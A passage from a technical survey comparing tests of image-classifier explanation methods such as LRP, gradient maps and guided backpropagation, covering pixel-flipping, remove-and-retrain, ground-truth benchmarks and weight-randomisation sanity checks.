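Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs and used it to compare LRP, the deconvnet and gradient maps. They divided each photograph into square regions and ranked the regions by heatmap value. Then they replaced the regions one after another with random noise, the most relevant first, and recorded the class score after each step. A better heatmap should make the score fall earlier. They summarised the fall as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

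AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original photograph, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same photograph after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all photographs.

For example, suppose that replacing three regions in one order takes the score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3. The drops from the original score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, and the AOPC is 17/4 = 4.25. If another order takes the score to 9, 7 and 3, the AOPC is 11/4 = 2.75. Both orders end at the same score, but the first removed the important regions earlier.

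Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet (objects), MIT Places (scenes) and SUN397 (scenes). They used an existing network trained on ImageNet for the object photographs and another trained on MIT Places for both scene collections. In each photograph, they replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7% of the image in total, with uniformly distributed random values. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. As a baseline, they replaced regions in random order.

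LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. The deconvnet came second and was clearly better than the random order. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggested that this was because the network had not been trained on photographs from SUN397, so its gradients there were unreliable. The methods differed most on ImageNet. A cluttered scene has evidence for its class almost everywhere, so the choice of regions to remove matters less.

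They also measured how noisy the heatmaps were by saving them as image files, since noise compresses badly.

| Average PNG file size | Gradient map | Deconvnet | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 177 KB | 164 KB | 154 KB |
| MIT Places | 183 KB | 167 KB | 155 KB |
| SUN397 | 183 KB | 166 KB | 154 KB |

Ranking the methods by file size gives the same order as ranking them by AOPC, but file size is much weaker evidence, because a method that showed the same blurred spot for every photograph would produce smaller files than any of them.

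Samek and colleagues argued that the test does not favour LRP, because it doesn't use conservation. That is true, since the AOPC depends only on the order of the regions. For the same reason, it can't confirm that the amounts of relevance are right. Multiplying every relevance by ten, or squaring a heatmap that has only positive values, would not change the AOPC.

The comparison may also have favoured LRP because its heatmaps keep signs and the gradient maps did not. Without signs, a region that lowers the class score could rank as high as one that raises it, and replacing such a region may raise the score. Gradient times input also keeps signs, but Samek and colleagues did not test it. One of their LRP settings was LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.01, which is close to LRP-0 and so to gradient times input. Their results are good evidence that LRP ranks regions better than gradient maps do, but they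 don't show how much of the lead came from LRP's propagation rules.

### Retraining the network after removing pixels

A photograph with a hundred squares of random noise is unlike anything in the network's training data. If its class score drops, the noise may have removed the evidence for the class, or the network may react badly to noise. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to tell these explanations apart. They replaced the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest in each photograph with the average colour, in both the training and test sets, and then trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. Because the new network was trained on photographs with replaced pixels, low accuracy probably means that the removed pixels contained information that the others don't.

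Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from every ImageNet photograph. The accuracy of the original network, a ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, rather than from missing information.

They also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

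The main experiment used ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food. Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods: gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. At every level of removal, from 10% to 90% of pixels, all three methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

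Some methods that combine many heatmaps did much better. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added. Averaging alone didn't help, but squaring the values before averaging (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance instead of their mean (VarGrad), gave results far better than random. Squaring a single heatmap made it only slightly better than random.

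Hooker and colleagues tested neither LRP nor the deconvnet, and they warned against treating their three basic methods as representative of others. They also pointed out two limitations of ROAR. It evaluates a heatmap on a different network from the one the heatmap explains, and if two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Suppose a network recognises cars by the front wheel alone and a heatmap correctly highlights that wheel. Once the front wheels are blanked out, the retrained network can learn to use the rear ones, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues expected to notice such cases by removing more pixels until accuracy suddenly dropped.

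A "worse than random" result is therefore weaker evidence against a gradient map than it sounds. Random removal takes pixels evenly from the whole photograph, while removal guided by a gradient map may concentrate on a few places and leave the rest intact. The result shows that the chosen pixels were not the only source of information about the class, but the original network may still have used them.

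### Blurred heatmaps score better

The shape of the removed area also affects the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran a ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth heatmaps, was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its heatmaps closed most of the gap.

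Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied this effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They began by removing pixels in two ways that use no information about any network, either scattered at random or as a single rectangle in a random place. The table shows accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, where lower accuracy means a better ROAR score.

| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
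|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can largely fill in scattered gaps, but it can't fill in a large hole. A method can therefore get a good ROAR score just by putting its high values next to each other.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps, or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Neither step uses the photograph or the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither can add information about the network to a heatmap. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons across three collections of images, and taking the largest nearby value did so in 74. In ROAD, a later version of ROAR intended to reduce its biases, the counts were 78 and 76.

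They also constructed an example in which a heatmap containing no information about the network gets the better score. Each image consists of two random binary pixels, and its label is the value of the first. The original heatmap highlights the pixel that the explained network is supposed to rely on, which is the first for some networks and the second for others. Removing the second pixel leaves the label visible in the first. A heatmap that always highlights the first pixel gets a better ROAR score because removing that pixel always destroys the label, even though this heatmap is the same for every network.

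Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the photograph. Part of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove, though neither paper measured how much.

### When faithful means different things

A user who wants to know whether a heatmap is faithful now has many tests to choose from, and the choice can decide the answer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders:

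- Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the highlighted features are removed. A larger fall is better.
- Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the highlighted features are kept. A smaller fall is better.
- Infidelity compares the change in the score that the relevances predict with the change that actually occurs, over many alterations of the input.

A made-up car classifier shows how two of these measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can conflict. It gives 0.8 points if at least one of the car's two wheels is visible and 0.2 for the maker's badge, so a full view of the car scores 1. One explanation highlights the left wheel and another highlights the badge. Removing the left wheel changes nothing, because the right one is still visible, while removing the badge lowers the score by 0.2, so the badge scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only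 the left wheel gives 0.8, while keeping only the badge gives 0.2, so the wheel scores higher on sufficiency. Both measurements are exact, so more data or a better way of hiding pixels wouldn't remove the conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues put eight criteria into a common mathematical form and sorted them into three groups. Criteria in the first group, such as infidelity, require relevances to predict changes in the score. Those in the second, such as the AOPC, require the score to fall when the highlighted features are altered. Those in the third, such as sufficiency, require the highlighted features to support the prediction by themselves. The researchers left out ROAR because it changes the network and not just its input.

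They concluded that the criteria disagree because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what people should learn about the network from an explanation. They argued that users should decide this based on the explanation's purpose, then choose a criterion to match. They applied this approach to a bank's procedure for explaining credit refusals to applicants, and found that the law and the purpose of refusal notices justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

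An LRP heatmap is supposed to divide a classifier's score among the pixels, so the natural test is whether each pixel gets the right amount. But the test that LRP's developers made popular checks only how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Checking the amounts in a trained image classifier would require already knowing how it reached its decision, so some researchers test heatmaps on cases simple enough for the right answer to be known.

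### A linear model with a known signal

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that an explanation method should at least work on a linear model, the simplest neural network. According to them, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and LRP all fail this test.

Their example has two inputs, which we can think of as two pixels. An object brightens only the left pixel, by an amount y that the model has to recover. The lighting brightens both pixels equally, by an amount ε that has nothing to do with y. The input is therefore

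x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1)

Kindermans and colleagues call the first term the signal and the second the distractor. The best weights are w = (1, −1), because subtracting the right pixel from the left cancels the lighting. With y = 2 and ε = 1, the input is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1), and the model correctly outputs 3 − 1 = 2.

The signal in this input is (2, 0), all of it in the left pixel. Gradient maps, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return a multiple of the weights, (1, −1), because they differ only in how they treat ReLUs and this model has none. The weights can be used to extract the signal, but they don't show which pixels contain it, because they depend heavily on the distractor. If the lighting brightened the right pixel twice as much as the left, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal would still be only in the left pixel.

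LRP-0 returns the contributions 3·1 = 3 and 1·(−1) = −1. Kindermans and colleagues define the correct relevances as the signal times the weights, which gives 2 and 0. LRP-0 adds the distractor's contributions, 1 and −1, which cancel in the output but appear separately in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues blame this for the noisy look of LRP-0 heatmaps.

Other LRP rules can't be relied on here either. The z-plus rule happens to give the correct answer, (2, 0), because only the left pixel contributes positively. But pixel values can be negative after subtracting the average image. With ε = −3, the input is (−1, −3) and the contributions are −1 and 3, so z-plus gives (0, 2), which puts all the relevance on the pixel without a signal.

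To find the signal, Kindermans and colleagues estimate from training data how each input varies with the unit's output. For a linear unit, the signal's direction is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of y, which in this example is (1, 0) if the lighting is independent of the object. They apply this estimate to every unit of a deep network in two methods, PatternNet for the signal and PatternAttribution for relevance. They report that in VGG-16 these learned directions captured more of the information in the units' inputs than the weights did, which suggests that cancelling distractors is also a large part of what units in a real network do.

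### Is the signal a fair standard?

The input (3, 1) could also arise if the object darkened the right pixel instead of brightening the left one, so that the signal had direction (0, −1), and the lighting added 3 to both pixels. With y = 2, the input would be 2·(0, −1) + 3·(1, 1) = (3, 1). The best weights would still be (1, −1) and the output would still be 2, but the signal would be (0, −2). No method that uses only the network and the input can give the right answer in both cases. Kindermans and colleagues recognised this, so their methods also use training data.

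So their standard concerns where the information about the object lies in the image, not what the network computes. The contributions of 3 and −1 describe the computation accurately, because the network does use the right-hand pixel. If that pixel were zero, the output would be 3 instead of 2.

The criticism seems fair to the deconvnet, because Zeiler and Fergus wanted their projections to show the input pattern that caused an activation, and (1, −1) is not that pattern. It is less fair to LRP, which Bach and colleagues presented as a way to divide up the classifier's output. But many people read a heatmap of a cat as showing where the network found the cat. For them, the linear model is a useful warning that a pixel can have high relevance because the network used it to cancel something out.

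### Shifting every pixel by a constant

In 2017, Kindermans and other researchers proposed another test, which Hooker and colleagues describe as a check on whether factors that don't affect a network's decision can change the explanation. The test adds a constant to every image and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. For example, if a filter's weights add up to 3 and every pixel rises by 1, lowering the filter's bias by 3 leaves its output unchanged. The adjusted network then processes the shifted images exactly as the old one processed the originals, so the heatmaps should be the same.

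The linear model's weights add up to zero, so adding 1 to both pixels turns (3, 1) into (4, 2) but leaves the output at 2, with no change to the bias. The gradient is (1, −1) in both cases, so it passes the test. The LRP-0 relevances change from (3, −1) to (4, −2), so LRP-0 fails. The relevance of blank space in the handwritten digits had the same weakness.

LRP-0 fails because the shift changes which shade zero, its reference value, stands for. The pixel-layer rule, whose limits move with the pixels, passes. It gives (1, 1) for the input (3, 1) when pixel values range from 0 to 4, and the same result for the shifted input (4, 2) when they range from 1 to 5.

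This seems a fair test of whether a heatmap depends on an unreported arbitrary choice. But the test is easy to pass, since even a method that produced the same heatmap for every image would do so. A method that fails may still give correct relevances. Any account of what a pixel contributed has to compare the pixel with some reference, and a researcher who chooses that reference deliberately has answered the objection. Heatmaps can also change when the image changes only slightly and the prediction stays the same, as the LRP-0 heatmap of the small network did near (2, 2).

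Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, accounted for such differences by giving each family of methods its own correct answer. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaos. From the equations they derived one correct answer for gradients, another for methods that compare the input with a fixed point, such as gradient times input and LRP, and a third for methods that let the user choose that point, such as integrated gradients. They concluded that these families measure different things and don't approximate a single true explanation.

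The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its explanations could be furthest from the references where its forecasts were best. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanation methods were at fault, because the references describe the physical system, and a network can predict a system accurately even when its slopes differ from those of the equations.

### Questions about rendered scenes

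Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a benchmark that is closer to real image recognition. They objected that existing tests removed pixels, retrained the network or randomised its weights, and so did not evaluate the network under the conditions in which people would use it. Comparing heatmaps with boxes drawn around objects in ordinary photographs avoids this problem, but a classifier may rely on the background. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that detect a flock of sheep in an empty green landscape.

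CLEVR-XAI consists of 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and about 140,000 questions about them. A typical simple question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object in the scene fits the description, so the relevance should be on that object. The network, which receives both the scene and the question, answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

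This test grades heatmaps by object outline, a method Bach and colleagues had rejected for digits. Arras and colleagues designed their scenes to address the problem. The background is the same in every scene and contains no information, and objects often touch or overlap, which makes it hard for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

They measured heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table gives the average mass accuracy for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

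| Method | All targets | Targets of more than 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop (z-plus in every layer) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Gradient maps and gradient times input scored below these, and the deconvnet and Grad-CAM were by far the worst. LRP did better when the network was more confident, reaching 0.90 where the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999.

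The best LRP setting was z-plus in the hidden layers and the pixel-layer rule at the bottom, the combination recommended in deep Taylor decomposition. Using LRP-epsilon in the last three layers made the results slightly worse or no different. Using LRP-epsilon in every layer did very poorly, although Samek and colleagues had found it slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta in 2015. Integrated gradients depended just as much on its reference image. With a black image, its mass accuracy was 0.27 instead of 0.71. Arras and colleagues expected that gradient times input would also have done better if they had coded the grey background as zero, which is an example of the constant-shift problem.

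These rankings contradict the earlier ones in several places. The deconvnet had come second, well ahead of gradient maps, when Samek and colleagues replaced regions with noise, but here it ranked below gradient maps. VarGrad had far outperformed its rivals in ROAR, but here it was no better than SmoothGrad, and both needed careful tuning to beat a plain gradient map. Guided backpropagation had done worse than random in ROAR, but Arras and colleagues thought it performed remarkably well for a method that needs only one backward pass. The tests also used different networks and images, so we can't say how much of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. LRP came first in both comparisons that included it, and its developers ran both.

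The benchmark assumes that the network uses only the target object. But a network may have to rule out other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere, and relevance on those objects would then be correct. Arras and colleagues checked the assumption with questions about colour, where the answer can only be found on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, so the assumption seems reasonable for simple questions. When LRP, Excitation Backprop or integrated gradients missed the target, the relevance mostly fell on other objects. All three put more than 90% of the relevance on objects of some kind.

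CLEVR-XAI supports LRP as a way of finding the right object, but it can't test whether negative relevance marks evidence against an answer. Its scores require positive values, so Arras and colleagues discarded the signs. For mass accuracy, they found it best to square the relevances, which gives more weight to the peaks of a heatmap. If the target has a relevance of 3 and the rest of the scene 1, the target's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after.

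They also chose the best version of each method using the same questions as in the comparison. This could help a method with as many settings as LRP, but it can't explain the whole result. Excitation Backprop uses a single LRP rule throughout, and its only setting is how to combine the colour channels. It would still have ranked above every method outside the LRP family.

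## Whether heatmaps depend on the class and on the learned weights

A heatmap can cover the right object without explaining why the network chose one class over another. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" should differ from the heatmap for "dog". Both heatmaps should also change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Researchers can check both requirements without knowing how the network reached its decision. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation had already done badly at distinguishing classes, and several LRP rules turned out to have a similar problem.

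### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared heatmaps from trained networks with heatmaps from the same networks after randomising their weights. In their main test, they randomised the output layer's weights, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer, recomputing the heatmap at each step. In a second test, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet images, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

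They also shuffled the training labels at random and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because it hasn't learned any real connection between images and classes. If a method gives much the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining the connection between images and classes.

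The result depends on how one measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by value, both with and without the signs of the heatmap. They also used two measures of visual structure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images and equals 1 for identical images, and the HOG measure compares the directions of edges. If randomising the weights flipped the signs of a heatmap's values at random but left their sizes the same, the correlation without signs would stay at 1, while the correlation with signs would be zero on average.

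Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found a programming error that caused some of this by keeping these heatmaps identical when the early layers changed. But in their own runs, guided backpropagation still gave the same heatmap after they randomised the last layer.

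With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. However, when the signs of the heatmap values were kept, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so a black background receives no relevance whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the structure of the image into the heatmap, and found that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

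Even an untrained network can produce a heatmap that looks like a sensible outline. When the two-pixel filter (1, −1) from the earlier example is applied to image A, (1, 4, 2, 1, 3), only the second and third units are active, and the ReLU outputs sum to (4 − 2) + (2 − 1) = 3. The gradient of this sum is (0, 1, 0, −1, 0), which is nonzero only at the two ends of the slope from 4 down to 1. At the pixel between them, the contributions of the two active units cancel. Adebayo and colleagues gave a similar argument for a 3 by 3 filter, and showed that a plain edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some of the heatmaps.

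"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested neither the deconvnet nor LRP. Its results for gradient times input also apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where the two methods are the same, but they don't show how the z-plus rule behaves.

### How the starting class disappears

Sixt and colleagues supplied the missing tests, along with a mathematical reason for what they found. Relevance moves down a layer through multiplication by a matrix whose entries are the shares that each unit passes to the units below. Under the z-plus rule no share is negative, and the shares in each column add up to 1. Suppose a layer has two units and the matrix is

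M = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1, starting from each of two classes, spreads through several layers that use this matrix.

| Layers passed | Starting from class 1, (1, 0) | Starting from class 2, (0, 1) | Difference in the first entry |
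|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.090 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.3, so after five layers the two results are almost the same. The difference shrinks because each layer mixes its inputs, and a weighted average of two vectors always lies between them.

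The two vectors in the last row are also the columns of M⁵. A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one and can be written as C = c·γᵀ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c·(γᵀv), which is the fixed pattern c times a number. The choice of class then affects only the heatmap's sign and strength, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes the difference in strength. This happened in the small network when the z-plus rule gave (1, 0) for the output f and (−14, 0) for g.

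Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of layers grows. Their proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a limited number of layers, but the product can converge quickly. In a simulation, the product of random non-negative matrices the size of those in VGG-16 reached rank one, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

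With LRP-0, the difference between the classes need not shrink, because the shares of relevance can be negative. The matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] also conserves relevance, since its columns add up to 1, but it sends (1, 0) to (2, −1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 2). Each layer that applies this matrix triples the difference between the classes.

The theorem still allows z-plus heatmaps to depend partly on the network. The shares depend on the activations, so each photograph gets its own heatmap. The layers nearest the pixels come last in the backward pass and have the most influence on the final pattern. The heatmap loses the information from the top of the network, where the decision between classes is made.

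### Which LRP rules are affected

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. First, they compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. Second, they randomised the weights from the top down. Third, they replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.

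In the first test, the heatmaps for the correct and random classes had an SSIM very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The methods split into the same two groups in the second test. The table shows the results for the different relevance rules and, for comparison, a related method called DeepLIFT.

| Rule | Does the starting relevance get lost? |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No |
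| z-plus | Yes, among the fastest; similarity above 0.999999 in the six-layer network |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 5, β = −4 | Less so in VGG-16, where the heatmaps are noisy; considerably in ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, z-plus or alpha-beta in the convolutional ones | Partly in VGG-16; yes in ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT | No |

Samek and colleagues recommended the setting α = 2, β = −1 in 2016. It allows negative relevance, but apparently not enough to stop the convergence. Sixt and colleagues didn't measure LRP-gamma. Since it lies between LRP-0 and z-plus, the result probably depends on γ.

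In VGG-16, the class can still change the coarse pattern of a composite heatmap, but not its fine detail. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging layer below it sends the same relevance pattern to every position in the 7 by 7 grid of the last feature maps. On a grid this small, a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix information from most of the image.

DeepLIFT provides the best check on the theory. It propagates differences between the image and a reference image, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other on the way down. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also lost information about the starting relevance, as expected from the argument about non-negative matrices. This makes it unlikely that the other methods failed for an unrelated reason.

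Sixt and colleagues thought that few people had noticed the problem because most photographs in the standard collections show only one kind of object. A heatmap that highlights the object looks right, even if it would look the same for any other class. They accepted that the problem may do little harm in some uses, such as predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features can be enough for the prediction and the scan contains no competing features.

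### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed that LRP heatmaps for different classes look alike. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the pixel-layer rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule in the layers above it. For each photograph, the heatmaps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a single heatmap for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred.

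This same combination of rules did best on CLEVR-XAI, where LRP found the right object more reliably than any other method. The two results are compatible because CLEVR-XAI doesn't test whether a heatmap can separate two classes in one forward pass. Its questions are part of the network's input, so a new question changes the activations and therefore the shares in every matrix that depends on them. Gu and colleagues kept the input the same and changed only the class, which enters at the top and can change the heatmap only if its effect persists through all the layers below.

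Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which are the same for every class and determine where relevance can go. Sixt and colleagues rejected this explanation. LRP-0 sends relevance through the same active units and switches as z-plus, but its heatmaps depend on the class. The masks and switches therefore don't explain why the amounts of relevance should be the same for every class.

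To bring out the differences, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second heatmap from the first:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

R is the usual heatmap for a class such as "zebra", and R_dual is a heatmap for "not a zebra". One version produces R_dual by dividing the zebra score equally among all the other classes and propagating it from there. The other starts from the zebra class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. In max(0, R − R_dual), the subtraction cancels out pixels that support every class, and the maximum removes pixels with more relevance for "not a zebra".

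In the example with M, the heatmaps after five layers are (0.5725, 0.4275) for class 1 and (0.5700, 0.4300) for class 2. Subtracting gives (0.0024, −0.0024), and removing the negative value leaves (0.0024, 0), which looks like (1, 0) after rescaling. The contrastive heatmap does depend on the class, but rescaling stretches a difference of a quarter of one per cent to the full range of the picture. The contrastive heatmap also fails to conserve relevance. Both original heatmaps start from the same score, so their difference sums to zero wherever they conserve relevance, and the total left after removing negative values is unrelated to the score.

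Sixt and colleagues concluded that neither contrastive LRP nor a contrastive form of Excitation Backprop solves the convergence problem. Contrastive Excitation Backprop uses negative weights only in the last layer. This makes heatmaps more sensitive to the class, but a network with more fully connected layers would lose that sensitivity.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the class scores and sets irrelevant pixels to zero, so that the classes compete. With this change, both gradient times input and LRP passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. This improves sensitivity, but a heatmap can change with the class and still highlight the wrong pixels.

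### Did the choice of images cause the failures?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a good method can fail the randomisation test if the images are too simple. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may do the same. The similarity is then not evidence against the method. Many ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, could have the same effect.

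They designed three tasks in which the correct heatmap should look different from that of a random network:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the halved digits from the whole ones. For whole digits, the guided backpropagation heatmaps now differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy, and the heatmaps for each network highlighted the right object.
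- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from the first group of classes. After further training on this task, the heatmaps of a ResNet-18 highlighted only the espresso. Before it, they had covered both photographs.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation did equally well on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer one over the other based on the randomisation test. Their experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned. But they compared networks with different training, and training changes the lower layers, which affect the heatmap even when the upper layers don't. A network that never has to identify the baboon can learn to filter it out in its lower layers. None of the three experiments kept one network fixed and compared heatmaps for two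 classes both present in the image. The experiments also left out LRP, so they don't test the argument about non-negative matrices.

### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, gave a more technical defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done worse than gradient methods when the weights were random. But they did much better than the same gradient methods when Binder and colleagues replaced the most relevant patches of a photograph with blurred ones.

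One of their explanations concerns the similarity measure. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Ignoring C, the factor is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each heatmap. The covariance stays the same, but the factor falls to 1.6/8 = 0.2. A method can therefore get a better result just by being noisy, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do look much like noise. Binder and colleagues proved that a random heatmap with no relation to the image gets close to the best possible score.

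Their other explanation is that a network with random upper layers still shares much with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, so a good heatmap should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. In their VGG-16 examples, a lake's surface and an area of grass remained irrelevant whatever the upper weights were.

Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomisation. For example, a unit with random weights, normally distributed around zero, might receive equal numbers of large and small activations, with the large ones ten times the size of the small ones. If the large activations have a positive total effect on the unit, the chance that the small ones have a greater effect is about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in a late block of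 ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. A faithful heatmap should then stay much the same.

Binder and colleagues did not dispute that a heatmap should depend on the weights. They concluded that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes a heatmap at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They also cited earlier work showing that integrated gradients passes once the comparison accounts for signs.

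This objection to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change is convincing, but it is much less convincing as a defence of the z-plus rule. Noise can make two heatmaps look less alike, which may explain why gradient maps pass, but it can't make the z-plus heatmaps for two classes nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues also compared two classes without randomising anything, so the arguments about partly random networks don't apply to that comparison. Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 example used a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, which was already known to keep some information about the class.

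The removal test and the class test may also disagree for a simpler reason, which is that they measure different properties of a heatmap. When a photograph has one main object, the removal test blurs the patches marked most relevant and gives a high score to any heatmap that covers the object, even one that is the same for every class.

### Attempts to repair the test and results since 2025

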